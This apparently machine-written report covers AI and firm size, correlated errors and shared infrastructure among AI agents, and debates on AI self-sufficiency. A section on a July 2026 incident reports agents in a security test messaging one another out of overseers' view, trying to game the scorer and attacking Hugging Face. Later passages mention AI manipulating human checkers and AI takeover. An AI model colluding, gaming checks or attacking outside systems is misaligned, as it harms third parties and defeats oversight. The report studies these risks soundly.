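Competence has dropped out. More skilled workers produce more, but their skill alone gives them no reason to form larger firms.

| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per member at that size, if competence is 1 |
|---|---|---|
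| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | No peak | Approaches 5.75 |
| Above 1 | No peak | Grows without limit |

Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.99 makes the best firm 29 times as large but only doubles output per member. Imas and colleagues call AI with coordination above 1 "supercooperative". Just above that threshold, at 1.05, a large firm would still have to become about a million times larger to double its output per member.

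Imas and colleagues concede that the formula is somewhat ad hoc. They chose it and the number 1.75 to make the example concrete, but they proved their main results for a wider class of formulas.

### Coders and writers

The example begins with six coders and six writers, all with a coordination of 0.75. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The product needs both skills, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding skill, $a$, and average writing skill, $b$:

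$$L = \frac{2}{1/a + 1/b}$$

This kind of average stays close to the weaker skill, so a team of excellent coders who write badly has low competence. A coder working alone has a competence of $2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8$ and produces 3.6. Six coders together have the same average skills and so the same competence, but their firm produces 5.0 per person.

A team of three coders and three writers averages 5 at both skills, which gives it a competence of 5. Output per person rises to 13.8, although each agent's skills are unchanged. Merging two such teams into one firm of twelve would lower output per person to 13.2, because coordination gets harder.

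Suppose an AI scores 3 at both tasks. Tested alone, it beats every person, with a competence of 3 against 1.8. But however many copies a firm runs, their average at each task is still 3. With the same coordination as the people, six copies produce only 8.3 each. To match the mixed human team, the copies would have to score 5 at both tasks, or raise their coordination to about 0.95 while still scoring 3. Imas and colleagues call the human team's advantage "mosaic intelligence".

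The example lets each worker apply both skills at once. If workers had to divide their time between tasks, as in a later version of the model, specialists would have a larger advantage. Coders could code full-time and writers could write full-time, while each AI copy would have to split its time between the two. The AI would then need to score 9 at both tasks to match the mixed team.

A Chinese news report, 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), says the same researchers tested the idea on 100 people in six subjects, including mathematics, science and culture. People's scores in one subject hardly predicted their scores in the others, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs. Psychologists usually find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the gain might be smaller in another group.

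Finally, the example adds two coordinators, which score only 1 at both tasks but have a coordination of 0.97. When one of them joins a team of six specialists, the team's total output rises from 82.7 to 91.0. The coordinator earns 2.41, compared with 0.70 for working alone.

### Four kinds of AI

In this model, the number of skilled people is fixed, which keeps their pay high, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI worker as it likes at a cost of 1 each. Unlike people, who have different strengths, the copies all have the same strengths and gaps.

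The fourteen people can sell to a market large enough to absorb anything they make, or to a niche market that buys at most 200 units. Anyone who does neither can earn 0.25 elsewhere. The table gives the results for four kinds of AI, with pay in units of the cost of running one copy.

| Kind of AI | AI skill | AI coordination | AI firms in the large market | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay | Coordinators employed |
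|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | 2.90 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | 0.39 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant firm | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 1 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | One giant firm | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the model, minimal AGI matches the average person in competence and coordination. Human teams are still far more productive, and everyone keeps a job. But specialists' pay falls by 30 per cent, because the extra output from AI firms lowers the price of what people make. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure.

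Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at both tasks, but its firms stay the same size because its coordination has not improved. The coordinators, who did worst on individual tests, now earn more than the specialists because they work with the AI copies, and better coordination is worth more when workers are highly skilled. Supercooperative AI removes that advantage. Even with mediocre skills, one AI firm can supply the whole large market, and about half the coordinators' work disappears.

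All twelve specialists keep their jobs in all four cases, even with superintelligent AI. They work in the niche market, which is too small for AI to gain much from scale, and accept pay only slightly above 0.25. This result holds close to the threshold of superintelligence, and Imas and colleagues did not work out what happens to these jobs as AI improves further. They stress that the four cases follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

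### From many firms to one

If coordination is below 1, a market ten times as large supports about ten times as many firms of the same size. Above 1, a larger firm always has lower costs, so a single firm can undercut any group of smaller ones. Imas and colleagues proved that as the market grows without limit, each firm's share shrinks to nothing if coordination is below 1, while almost all output comes from firms as large as the market if it is above 1. In the latter case, the division of labour is limited only by the size of the market, which was Smith's limit, and no longer by the cost of coordination, which was Becker and Murphy's.

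A single firm's cost advantage can be small. For large firms, the cost of producing a quantity $Q$ is proportional to $Q^{1/c}$, so dividing production equally between two firms multiplies the total cost by $2^{1-1/c}$. Two firms cost only 3.4 per cent more than one when coordination $c$ is 1.05, but 30 per cent more when it is 1.60.

The change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large market, but firms grow very quickly as coordination approaches 1. The formula gives a best size of 174 when coordination is 0.99 and 1,749 when it is 0.999. An improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark could therefore reorganise an industry, while large gains in skill might leave firms the same size.

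In firms that employ both people and AI, growth can lead to more growth. Good coordination is worth more in a larger firm, so if the AI coordinates better than people do, a growing firm replaces people with AI copies. This improves the firm's average coordination, which makes further growth worthwhile. If people coordinate better, replacing them with AI slows the firm's growth.

As coordination rises beyond the threshold, the giant firm eventually needs fewer agents. With the skills of minimal AGI, supplying a million units would take about 60,000 copies at a coordination of 1.05 and about 1,400 at 1.60. Imas and colleagues describe this as firm size rising and then falling, but the smaller workforce still supplies the entire market.

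According to the paper, regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent such a "firm singularity" in practice. The model also assumes that even a firm with the whole market makes no profit, because a rival could replace it. A real firm in that position might own the data, computers or permissions that a rival needed, and could then raise prices or refuse some customers.

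### Gradual and sudden job losses

People can lose their jobs in this model long before a giant firm appears. Imas and colleagues showed how by raising what people could earn elsewhere from 0.25 to 1 and following two paths.

On one path, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI skill rises from 3 to 3.4. People and AI copies work in the same firm, which starts with the equivalent of 4.6 human specialists. The firm gradually replaces these specialists with AI and has none left when AI skill reaches about 3.3.

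On the other path, AI skill stays at 4 and coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, and then they all lose them. By then they work in human-only firms that compete with AI-only firms, so customers switch as soon as the AI firms become cheaper. Each AI firm has only about eleven copies. The specialists' pay falls from 1.14 to 1 before the jobs disappear, so people could see some warning in wages but not in employment figures.

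### Where current AI stands

Imas and colleagues place today's AI well below the threshold. They cite the poor results of agent teams in many experiments, and Toby Ord's estimate that a team's output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten times as many agents would then produce only three to five times as much. If we treat that power as $c$, the formula gives a best size of 2.4 to 4.5 agents.

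These figures probably understate what large teams are worth. Imas and colleagues point out that the estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner, which is a major reason to run many agents at once. They recommend measuring directly how output grows with the number of identical copies when each has a fixed amount of computing.

Early evidence from companies fits the model's prediction that better AI skills alone will not produce larger firms. Imas and colleagues cite a study in which start-ups built around AI employed 25 per cent fewer people than others founded at the same time. But the model counts AI copies as members of a firm, so a start-up with few employees and thousands of agents would be large by that measure. The researchers therefore want firms' spending on AI recorded alongside their payrolls.

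### Cheaper firms or cheaper markets

Firms in this model don't buy anything from one another, so it leaves out transaction costs, which AI agents could also reduce. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents might find suppliers, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. Companies could then buy more of what they now make themselves. Lower transaction costs can also overload a market. For example, when employers receive too many AI-written job applications, good candidates are harder to find.

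*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) expresses the choice between making and buying in a simple formula, using legal work as its example. Suppose a company pays a fixed cost of $K$ a year to keep a legal speciality in-house, plus $v$ for each job, while an outside firm charges $p$ per job. If $p$ is higher than $v$, the company should do the work itself when it has at least

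$$\frac{K}{p-v}$$

jobs a year. With invented costs of $K$ = 50,000, $v$ = 100 and $p$ = 300, that is 250 jobs. If AI halves only the company's own costs, the number falls to 100, so more companies do their own legal work. If AI halves all three, it stays at 250. If the outside price falls by two-thirds while the company's costs halve, it rises to 500, and more companies buy from specialists.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, forecast that shared protocols will break many large companies up into markets of very narrow AI specialists. They think this is most likely where knowledge changes fast, because an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many customers. The forecast holds only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of specialists involved. If specialists' mistakes interact, or a few companies take control of the protocols,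 they expect large firms to return. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents, so they have an interest in the forecast.

Whether agents form large firms could depend on who controls the connections between them, whatever the agents can do. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, contrast an open web, where any agent can deal with any other, with "walled gardens" whose owners decide which agents may take part. A walled garden can screen out fraudulent agents, but it leaves specialists dependent on its owner for access to customers.

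Hadfield and Koh give reasons to expect larger firms. AI agents can share information almost instantly, whereas people can explain only part of what they know. Many people would also rather avoid work, but developers might be able to train agents not to shirk. A firm can also use data from its agents' work to improve every copy of them, which would lower its costs as it grew. They also describe an earlier model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few firms that each operate in many industries. The model of Imas and colleagues has a single product in each market, so it does not cover firms of this kind.

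Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, also predict larger firms, for a different reason. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much useful knowledge exists only in the minds of people on the spot. AI can turn more of that knowledge into data that a head office can collect, and can help the head office process it. Suppose a company has $N$ shops, and central direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by $\lambda$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of that effort's value that a manager could obtain without the head office. If the head office can process information from only $k$ shops, central ownership is certain to be better when

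$$\lambda > \frac{N}{k}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With ten shops and $\alpha = 0.2$, central direction would have to multiply the value of effort by more than 6.2 if the head office could handle only two shops, but by just 1.24 if it could handle all ten. Mrs. Fields Cookies did something similar in the 1980s, when its headquarters used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and give away samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect even an all-AI economy to leave some decisions to local agents, where signals are slow or unreliable or where contracts cannot cover every event.

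Agents could specialise even under central ownership. One company could own a thousand different specialist agents, which would depend on one another as much as separate firms do. Many independent firms could also all run the same generalist model.

### A firm of copies or a web of specialists

The giant firm in Imas and colleagues' model is an extreme case of size without specialisation. A firm gets almost all the gain from dividing work by the time it has 174 members. A supercooperative firm keeps gaining beyond that size because its copies build on one another's work.

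Even the small AI firms depend on the formula's assumption that identical copies gain as much from dividing work as people do. But the copies have nothing to learn by specialising. If they gained nothing from dividing work, the second factor would equal 1, and each copy would do best alone whenever coordination was below 1. They might still gain from having less to keep track of, as agents do on long tasks.

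The model also includes only one kind of AI. Two AIs, one with the coders' skills and one with the writers', could form mixed teams and reach a competence of 5, just as people do, and developers already customise base models for different work. The model therefore shows how varied people might compete with uniform AI, but not whether AIs would specialise among themselves. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a job market, suggests that the variety of work matters. When agents could take on many jobs at once, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share of the work, and a single agent could dominate the whole market if every job needed the same skill. More varied jobs spread the work more evenly.

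The model of Imas and colleagues includes no accidents or missing supplies, so a firm's size and its members' abilities determine its output exactly. But its formula can be used to calculate what a firm would lose if some members stopped working. Three coders and three writers produce 82.7. Without the coders, the writers produce 14.2, a fall of 83 per cent. Six copies that score 5 at both tasks, with the same coordination, also produce 82.7, but three of them can still produce 39.4, a fall of 52 per cent. Generalist copies are therefore more resilient when some of them fail and the others keep working.

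A flaw in the base model could stop all six copies at once. Hadfield and Koh warn that copying the same agent within and between firms could produce mistakes that do not cancel out across the economy. They compare this to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that cut about $1 trillion from share values in 15 minutes. A second firm using a different and equally good base model would protect customers against some of these failures. At a coordination of 1.05, dividing production between the two firms would add only 3.4 per cent to costs. Competition would still eliminate the second firm in this economic model, because the model assumes that suppliers never fail and so gives no value to a backup.

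## What AI agents depend on in common, 2024 to 2026

A second AI firm is a useful backup only if it can keep working when the first fails. Two competing firms may still run the same base model, rent computers from the same cloud company or use chips from the same factory, and then a single fault can stop both.

### Shared layers

Suppose a company buys three agents from different suppliers, one to draft contracts, one to keep the accounts and one to translate. Each has its own instructions, tools and data, but all three may run on the same base model. If they do, an outage at the model's provider stops them all, and a flaw in the model can cause mistakes in all three kinds of work at the same time. Replacing the translation agent helps only if the new one runs on a different model, and the company may have no way to find out whether it does.

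*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) divides the possible sources of failure in an AI system into eleven layers, with hardware and power near the bottom, models and data in the middle, and agents at the top. Failures can spread in both directions, but Xing and Lin expect them to spread upwards more often, because each layer depends on the ones beneath it.

Few companies supply the base models. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that over 80 per cent of deployments depend on just three providers. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5 per cent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and that three providers received 88 per cent of business spending on models in 2025. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market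 shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. Kohli's sums are 0.66 for chatbot use and 0.28 for business spending, which correspond to about 1.5 and 3.6 equal-sized providers.

Cloud computing is almost as concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 per cent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023 and 63 per cent two years later. These figures cover all kinds of computing. Each company also runs many separate data centres, so one fault rarely stops its whole cloud.

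The supply of chips is more concentrated still. Nvidia designs most of the processors that run large AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, along with many of the best chips from Nvidia's rivals. A failure at TSMC would not stop agents soon, because chips already in use would keep working for years. A power cut, by contrast, can stop a data centre at once if its generators fail. Agents also share software packages and communication protocols, and a security flaw in a popular one could expose agents from many developers on the same day.

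### Two outages in 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and the AI search service Perplexity, among many others. It lasted more than fourteen hours. Amazon attributed it to the software that keeps the network address of a widely used database up to date. Amazon ran three copies of this software in case one failed. One copy fell behind and applied an old address plan just as another was deleting old plans, which left the database with no address.

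The backup copies had caused the original fault, and the software could not repair the damage. Engineers restored the address by hand, and the database recovered in less than three hours. Most of the delay came from the system that starts new virtual computers, which relied on that database. By the time the database recovered, this system had a growing backlog that it could not clear. Engineers had to hold back new requests and restart parts of it, and it did not fully recover until the afternoon.

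The second outage, on 18 November 2025, hit rival AI services together. It began at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare reported that a database change had doubled the size of a file it uses to recognise automated visitors. It sent the file to its machines around the world, where the file exceeded a built-in limit and crashed the software that handles traffic. Engineers replaced the file with an earlier version. Most traffic was flowing normally after about three hours, and all services were working normally after nearly six. Users had trouble reaching both ChatGPT and Claude, so anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

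Trout and colleagues judge that the large cloud companies have a good overall record of staying online, but that base model providers have yet to establish one.

### How often models make the same mistake

Unlike an outage, a shared mistake can go unnoticed, especially when one AI checks another's work and both get the same thing wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. Good models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers compared each pair only on questions both models got wrong. In the group of 71, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the group of 349,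 the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how alike models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. But models still seem to be more alike than people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2026 study of coordination games, found that when players had no reason to match one another, language models' choices were much more uniform than people's.

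More accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. In the group of 71, Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts that two models from different companies, both of average accuracy, will give the same wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74 per cent. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. In the group of 349, a shared company adds 7 points and a shared architecture 8. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that mistakes became more similar as ability rose among 130 models, even though it compared each model only with those from other developers.

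Models from different companies can also be very similar. When Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Using both would have given a buyer almost no variety.

To see how this similarity might affect hiring, the researchers simulated employers who used AI to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview ($0.75^{20}$). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of this agreement may be justified, since good employers would all reject an unqualified applicant.

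### Many votes that count as two

If every pair in a group of $N$ models has a correlation of $\rho$ between its errors, the group carries as much independent information as this many unrelated models:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. At that correlation, the panel is calculated to be equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and a thousand judges would be equivalent to only 2.55. All nine were wrong together on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) similarly argues that adding agents built on the same base model cannot remove the risk of losses that comes from the model itself.

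Even correlations between pairs can give too hopeful a picture, because they do not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose models A, B and C answer the same four questions in two different cases:

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair shares one error, so comparing the models in pairs would show no difference between the cases. But in the first case at least one model answers each question correctly, while in the second all three fail on a quarter of the questions.

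Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that real models are closer to the second case. On 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent, all 67 models from 21 providers were wrong. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent. No system that picks one of these models' answers could therefore score above 94.8 per cent on that test. Because there were only 17 such failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

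An earlier comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some cases like this, so they may overstate how often models fail together.

### When shared information is wrong

Acting alike can help when the agents are right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one asset whose true value they controlled. Some traders were language models and the rest bought and sold at random. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value, because the models all bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high.

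The researchers then falsely told every language model, in the same commentary, that the published estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. This time, the price moved further from the true value as more language models joined. When all the traders were language models, the average error was five to seven times the baseline.

In a separate test, Ross and colleagues compared seven models on the part of their trading that a gap between price and value could not explain. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. This second finding conflicts with Kim and colleagues' results, though seven models make only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a modest effect. Each simulated market used only one kind of language model, so the simulations did not test whether a mixture would have resisted the false commentary better.

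### The July 2026 incident

Real agents have also acted on a shared false belief. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to study the agents' records on its premises for six days. Two of the three were from the evaluation group METR, and their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

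OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of computer-security skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but errors in the test made some tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found they could leave messages for one another through an internal service they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

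The agents did not need to attack anyone to pass the test. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce answers that the automatic scorer would have accepted. But they had concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so hundreds of them spent their effort on getting round a check that OpenAI had not set up.

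The agents divided the work among themselves. One became a major coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Other agents split their assignments and passed parts on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents built and maintained tools for the group. Others recruited agents that had little time left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. The agents also developed conventions for claiming work and telling others to stop, but they sometimes still came into conflict.

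Nobody had planned this organisation. Its roles resembled the temporary ones in Dochkina's experiments, and probably depended more on when an agent arrived, what it knew and how much budget it had left than on any special skill. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that no single agent could have, partly because some agents sacrificed their own tasks to get information. But the group never found a general way to deceive the scorer in the period studied, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of its coordination was useful rather than distracting. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified.

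Among 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90 per cent joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They may have joined because they had similar training, or because the messages persuaded them. The incident cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the agents were both alike and in contact with one another. The counts are approximate, because the investigators had to use AI to sort most of the records and found it often unreliable.

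### Using different models

Using a variety of base models, the most obvious protection against a shared flaw, may help less than people expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models in five families. They used the models' internal states to measure how often both models in a pair accepted the same false statement. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the internal states, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

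The reason is that two models can make the same mistake by coincidence as well. If each accepts a false statement with probability $p$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both accept it with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false statements, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false statements that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both models so that each accepts only 15 per cent reduces that share to 6.8 per cent. A buyer who picks a less accurate model for the sake of variety can therefore end up worse off.

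Chen's results agree. When models were equally good, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model. But on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat using the best one alone, because it was hard to predict which model would be right. These findings concern mistakes, but a second provider that does not rely on the same cloud or network can still protect against outages, even if its model makes the same errors.

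### Varying the rules

Kohli used 33 years of real share returns to simulate a stock market in which millions of people rely on AI advisers. If the advisers' views of the market are as similar as current evidence suggests, the advisers amount to about 2.0 independent investors at today's concentration of chatbot providers. Dividing the clients among a very large number of providers would raise this only to 3.5, because models from different providers still tend to agree. Besides their views, agents can also differ in when and how they act.

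In the simulation, having more providers did not prevent waves of selling, and changed the worst falls that the advisers caused by only 0.2 per cent. Most of the damage came from automatic safety rules that made many agents sell at once when prices became volatile or losses passed a limit. Kohli then gave the agents different limits, spread their trades over several days and added a brake on their combined trading. Together these changes cut the worst falls by 63 per cent, at no measurable cost to clients.

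This seems to contradict Ross and colleagues, who found that shared opinions could badly distort a market. Their market had only one asset, so a shared mistake always pushed its price the wrong way. Kohli's had twenty, and agents with a mistaken view mostly moved money from one share to another, which left the overall market roughly unchanged. Shared models may therefore be more dangerous where agents have few alternatives. Having a variety of providers was still valuable in Kohli's simulation, because concentration multiplied the harm from a compromised provider by about 5.7.

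### Spare capacity

Companies can already switch to another provider, or to a smaller model, when their usual one fails. Trout and colleagues point out that these arrangements protect individual firms and were not designed for a failure that affects everyone. They propose shared standards for automatically spreading requests across the remaining providers.

Switching to another provider after a failure works only if the remaining providers have enough spare capacity. Suppose three providers can each handle 100 units of work and normally handle 90. If one fails, the other two can take on only 20 of its 90 units, so about a quarter of all work goes undone. To cover the loss of any one provider, all three would have to run at no more than two-thirds of capacity, so the industry would need 50% more capacity than it normally uses. Without enough spare capacity, automatic switching could also overload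 the remaining providers and cause them to fail in turn.

Xing and Lin note that backups require more computing, energy, cooling and maintenance. They suggest matching the amount of redundancy to the risk, so that a routine translation might get no second check while a decision about a power station got several. This saves money but depends on someone recognising a dangerous situation in advance, which can be hard. Amazon's outage, for example, began with a small timing error in software that had worked for years.

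### Barriers and automatic halts

Another approach is to limit the damage agents can do outside their own markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving agents separate markets and perhaps a separate currency, with rules on exchanging it for ordinary money. A crash among agents would then be less likely to spread to the human economy. They accept that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because its value comes from what it does for people outside.

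They also doubt that anyone will build the barriers by default. How closely the two economies are connected depends on many companies and governments, none of which controls it alone. A company that kept its agents behind a barrier could lose business to one that did not. No one has tried such a barrier on a whole economy, and in the July incident isolation failed even inside one company's test.

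In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatic halts like those on stock exchanges. A sudden rise in transactions, or one group of agents taking over a large share of the computing power, would trigger a response. At first the system might charge more for each transaction or slow down the busiest agents. In an emergency it would pause everything except essential work until investigators understood the problem. Their other market rules include registering each agent to a legal owner and requiring agents to put up a deposit that they lose if they cause harm.

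Such rules would make careful agents slower and more expensive, and customers might choose careless ones instead. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more, but admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate. A halt also stops useful work, and a false alarm could do more harm than the problem it was meant to prevent. Kohli's simulation supports only the narrower idea of a brake on trading, and only when combined with other measures.

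Some of the rules also rely on AI judges to decide whether an agent has done its job. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to provide these judges, but formal independence may not be enough. Kim and colleagues found that models gave too much credit when marking the answers of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The problem was worst when both models came from the same company.

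### Stress tests and human fallback

A stress test estimates how a system would cope with a particular disaster. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system by the end of 2026. Trout and colleagues want insurers and regulators to model the failure of a major AI provider as they already model hurricanes and terrorist attacks. Trout's employer maintains a safety standard for AI agents, so it stands to gain if insurers give these risks more attention.

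The main difficulty is finding out which agents use which models, clouds and packages, which companies often keep secret. Testers would also have to choose the right thing to measure. In 240 simulated economies, Kohli's index of how strongly agents' combined trading moved prices explained 56 per cent of the variation in later losses when tested on cases not used to build it, while the concentration of providers explained none. A test that removed one provider at a time could also miss the most destructive combinations, like the pairs of firms that Fialkowski and colleagues found in Ecuador.

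People can take over when automatic systems fail, as Amazon's and Cloudflare's engineers did in 2025. Xing and Lin recommend that agents pass a decision to a person when the underlying model is too uncertain. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could produce far more decisions than people can check, and that a very capable system might manipulate the people checking it.

A shared fault would make the shortage of people much worse. Suppose agents make 10,000 decisions an hour and normally refer 1 per cent of them to people, who take six minutes over each. Ten people can handle that. If a fault in the base model makes the agents refer half of their decisions, the work requires 500 people. They would all have to be available at short notice and still know how to do the job, so someone would have to pay for their training and practice even in years without a fault.

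## Could AI do without people, or people without AI? The debate of 2025 and 2026

AI systems need people even when nothing has gone wrong. People run the power stations that supply data centres, mend the cables that connect those centres, and mine the metals used in chips. People are also coming to rely on AI for work they used to do themselves. Researchers disagree about how long AI will go on needing people and whether this mutual dependence makes people safer.

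### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defined a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, factories and power stations, and the robots that maintain them. The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do, so AI that knew how to run a power station would not yet be self-sufficient if people still ran them all.

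To survive without people, AI systems would have to keep the electricity on, using robots to repair power lines and buildings. They could make some extra copies of themselves by shrinking their software. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build more data centres. Over longer periods, they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

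Self-sufficiency matters for the risk of extinction because AI systems that killed everyone before achieving it would soon lose their power supply. But Cotra warns that AI could take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or threatening them.

In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In their debate, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

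Lee's caution comes from watching other robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they would probably soon be everywhere. The company has grown much larger, but its robots are still far from common. Self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly a decade ago, and it proved very hard to predict how long the remaining 1 per cent would take.

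### Robot hands and repairs

Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but so far the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is their software, so better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and moves very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, partly because it heals. A robot whose elbow motor wore out every week would cost too much to keep running.

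The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, is more pessimistic about robot hands than Lee. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, summarised his argument as being that robots lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they have no suitable data to learn from. Newer robot hands have more sensors. Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* lists 288 touch-sensing channels across the fingers and palm, and force sensors in the fingertips. These could help supply the missing data, but they do not prove that a robot can learn from it.

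Honda also reports that its hand has completed 450,000 test cycles. At one grip every 13 seconds, that is about 200 eight-hour shifts. Only 24,000 of those cycles, or about 11 shifts, involved lifting 5 kilograms. The hand may well last longer than its tests, but the published figures cover far less than decades of work.

Results from factories improved quickly in 2026. One robot performed 2,283 tasks in a shift at a tablet factory without a mistake, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports a success rate of 99.9 per cent over a 140-hour run. At that success rate, a robot performing 2,283 tasks a shift would fail about twice a shift, and only about one shift in ten would be free of errors. In a Xiaomi car plant, another humanoid's success rate at fitting nuts rose from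 90.2 to 98 per cent by July, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*. With one attempt every 76 seconds, it would still fail seven or eight times in an eight-hour shift.

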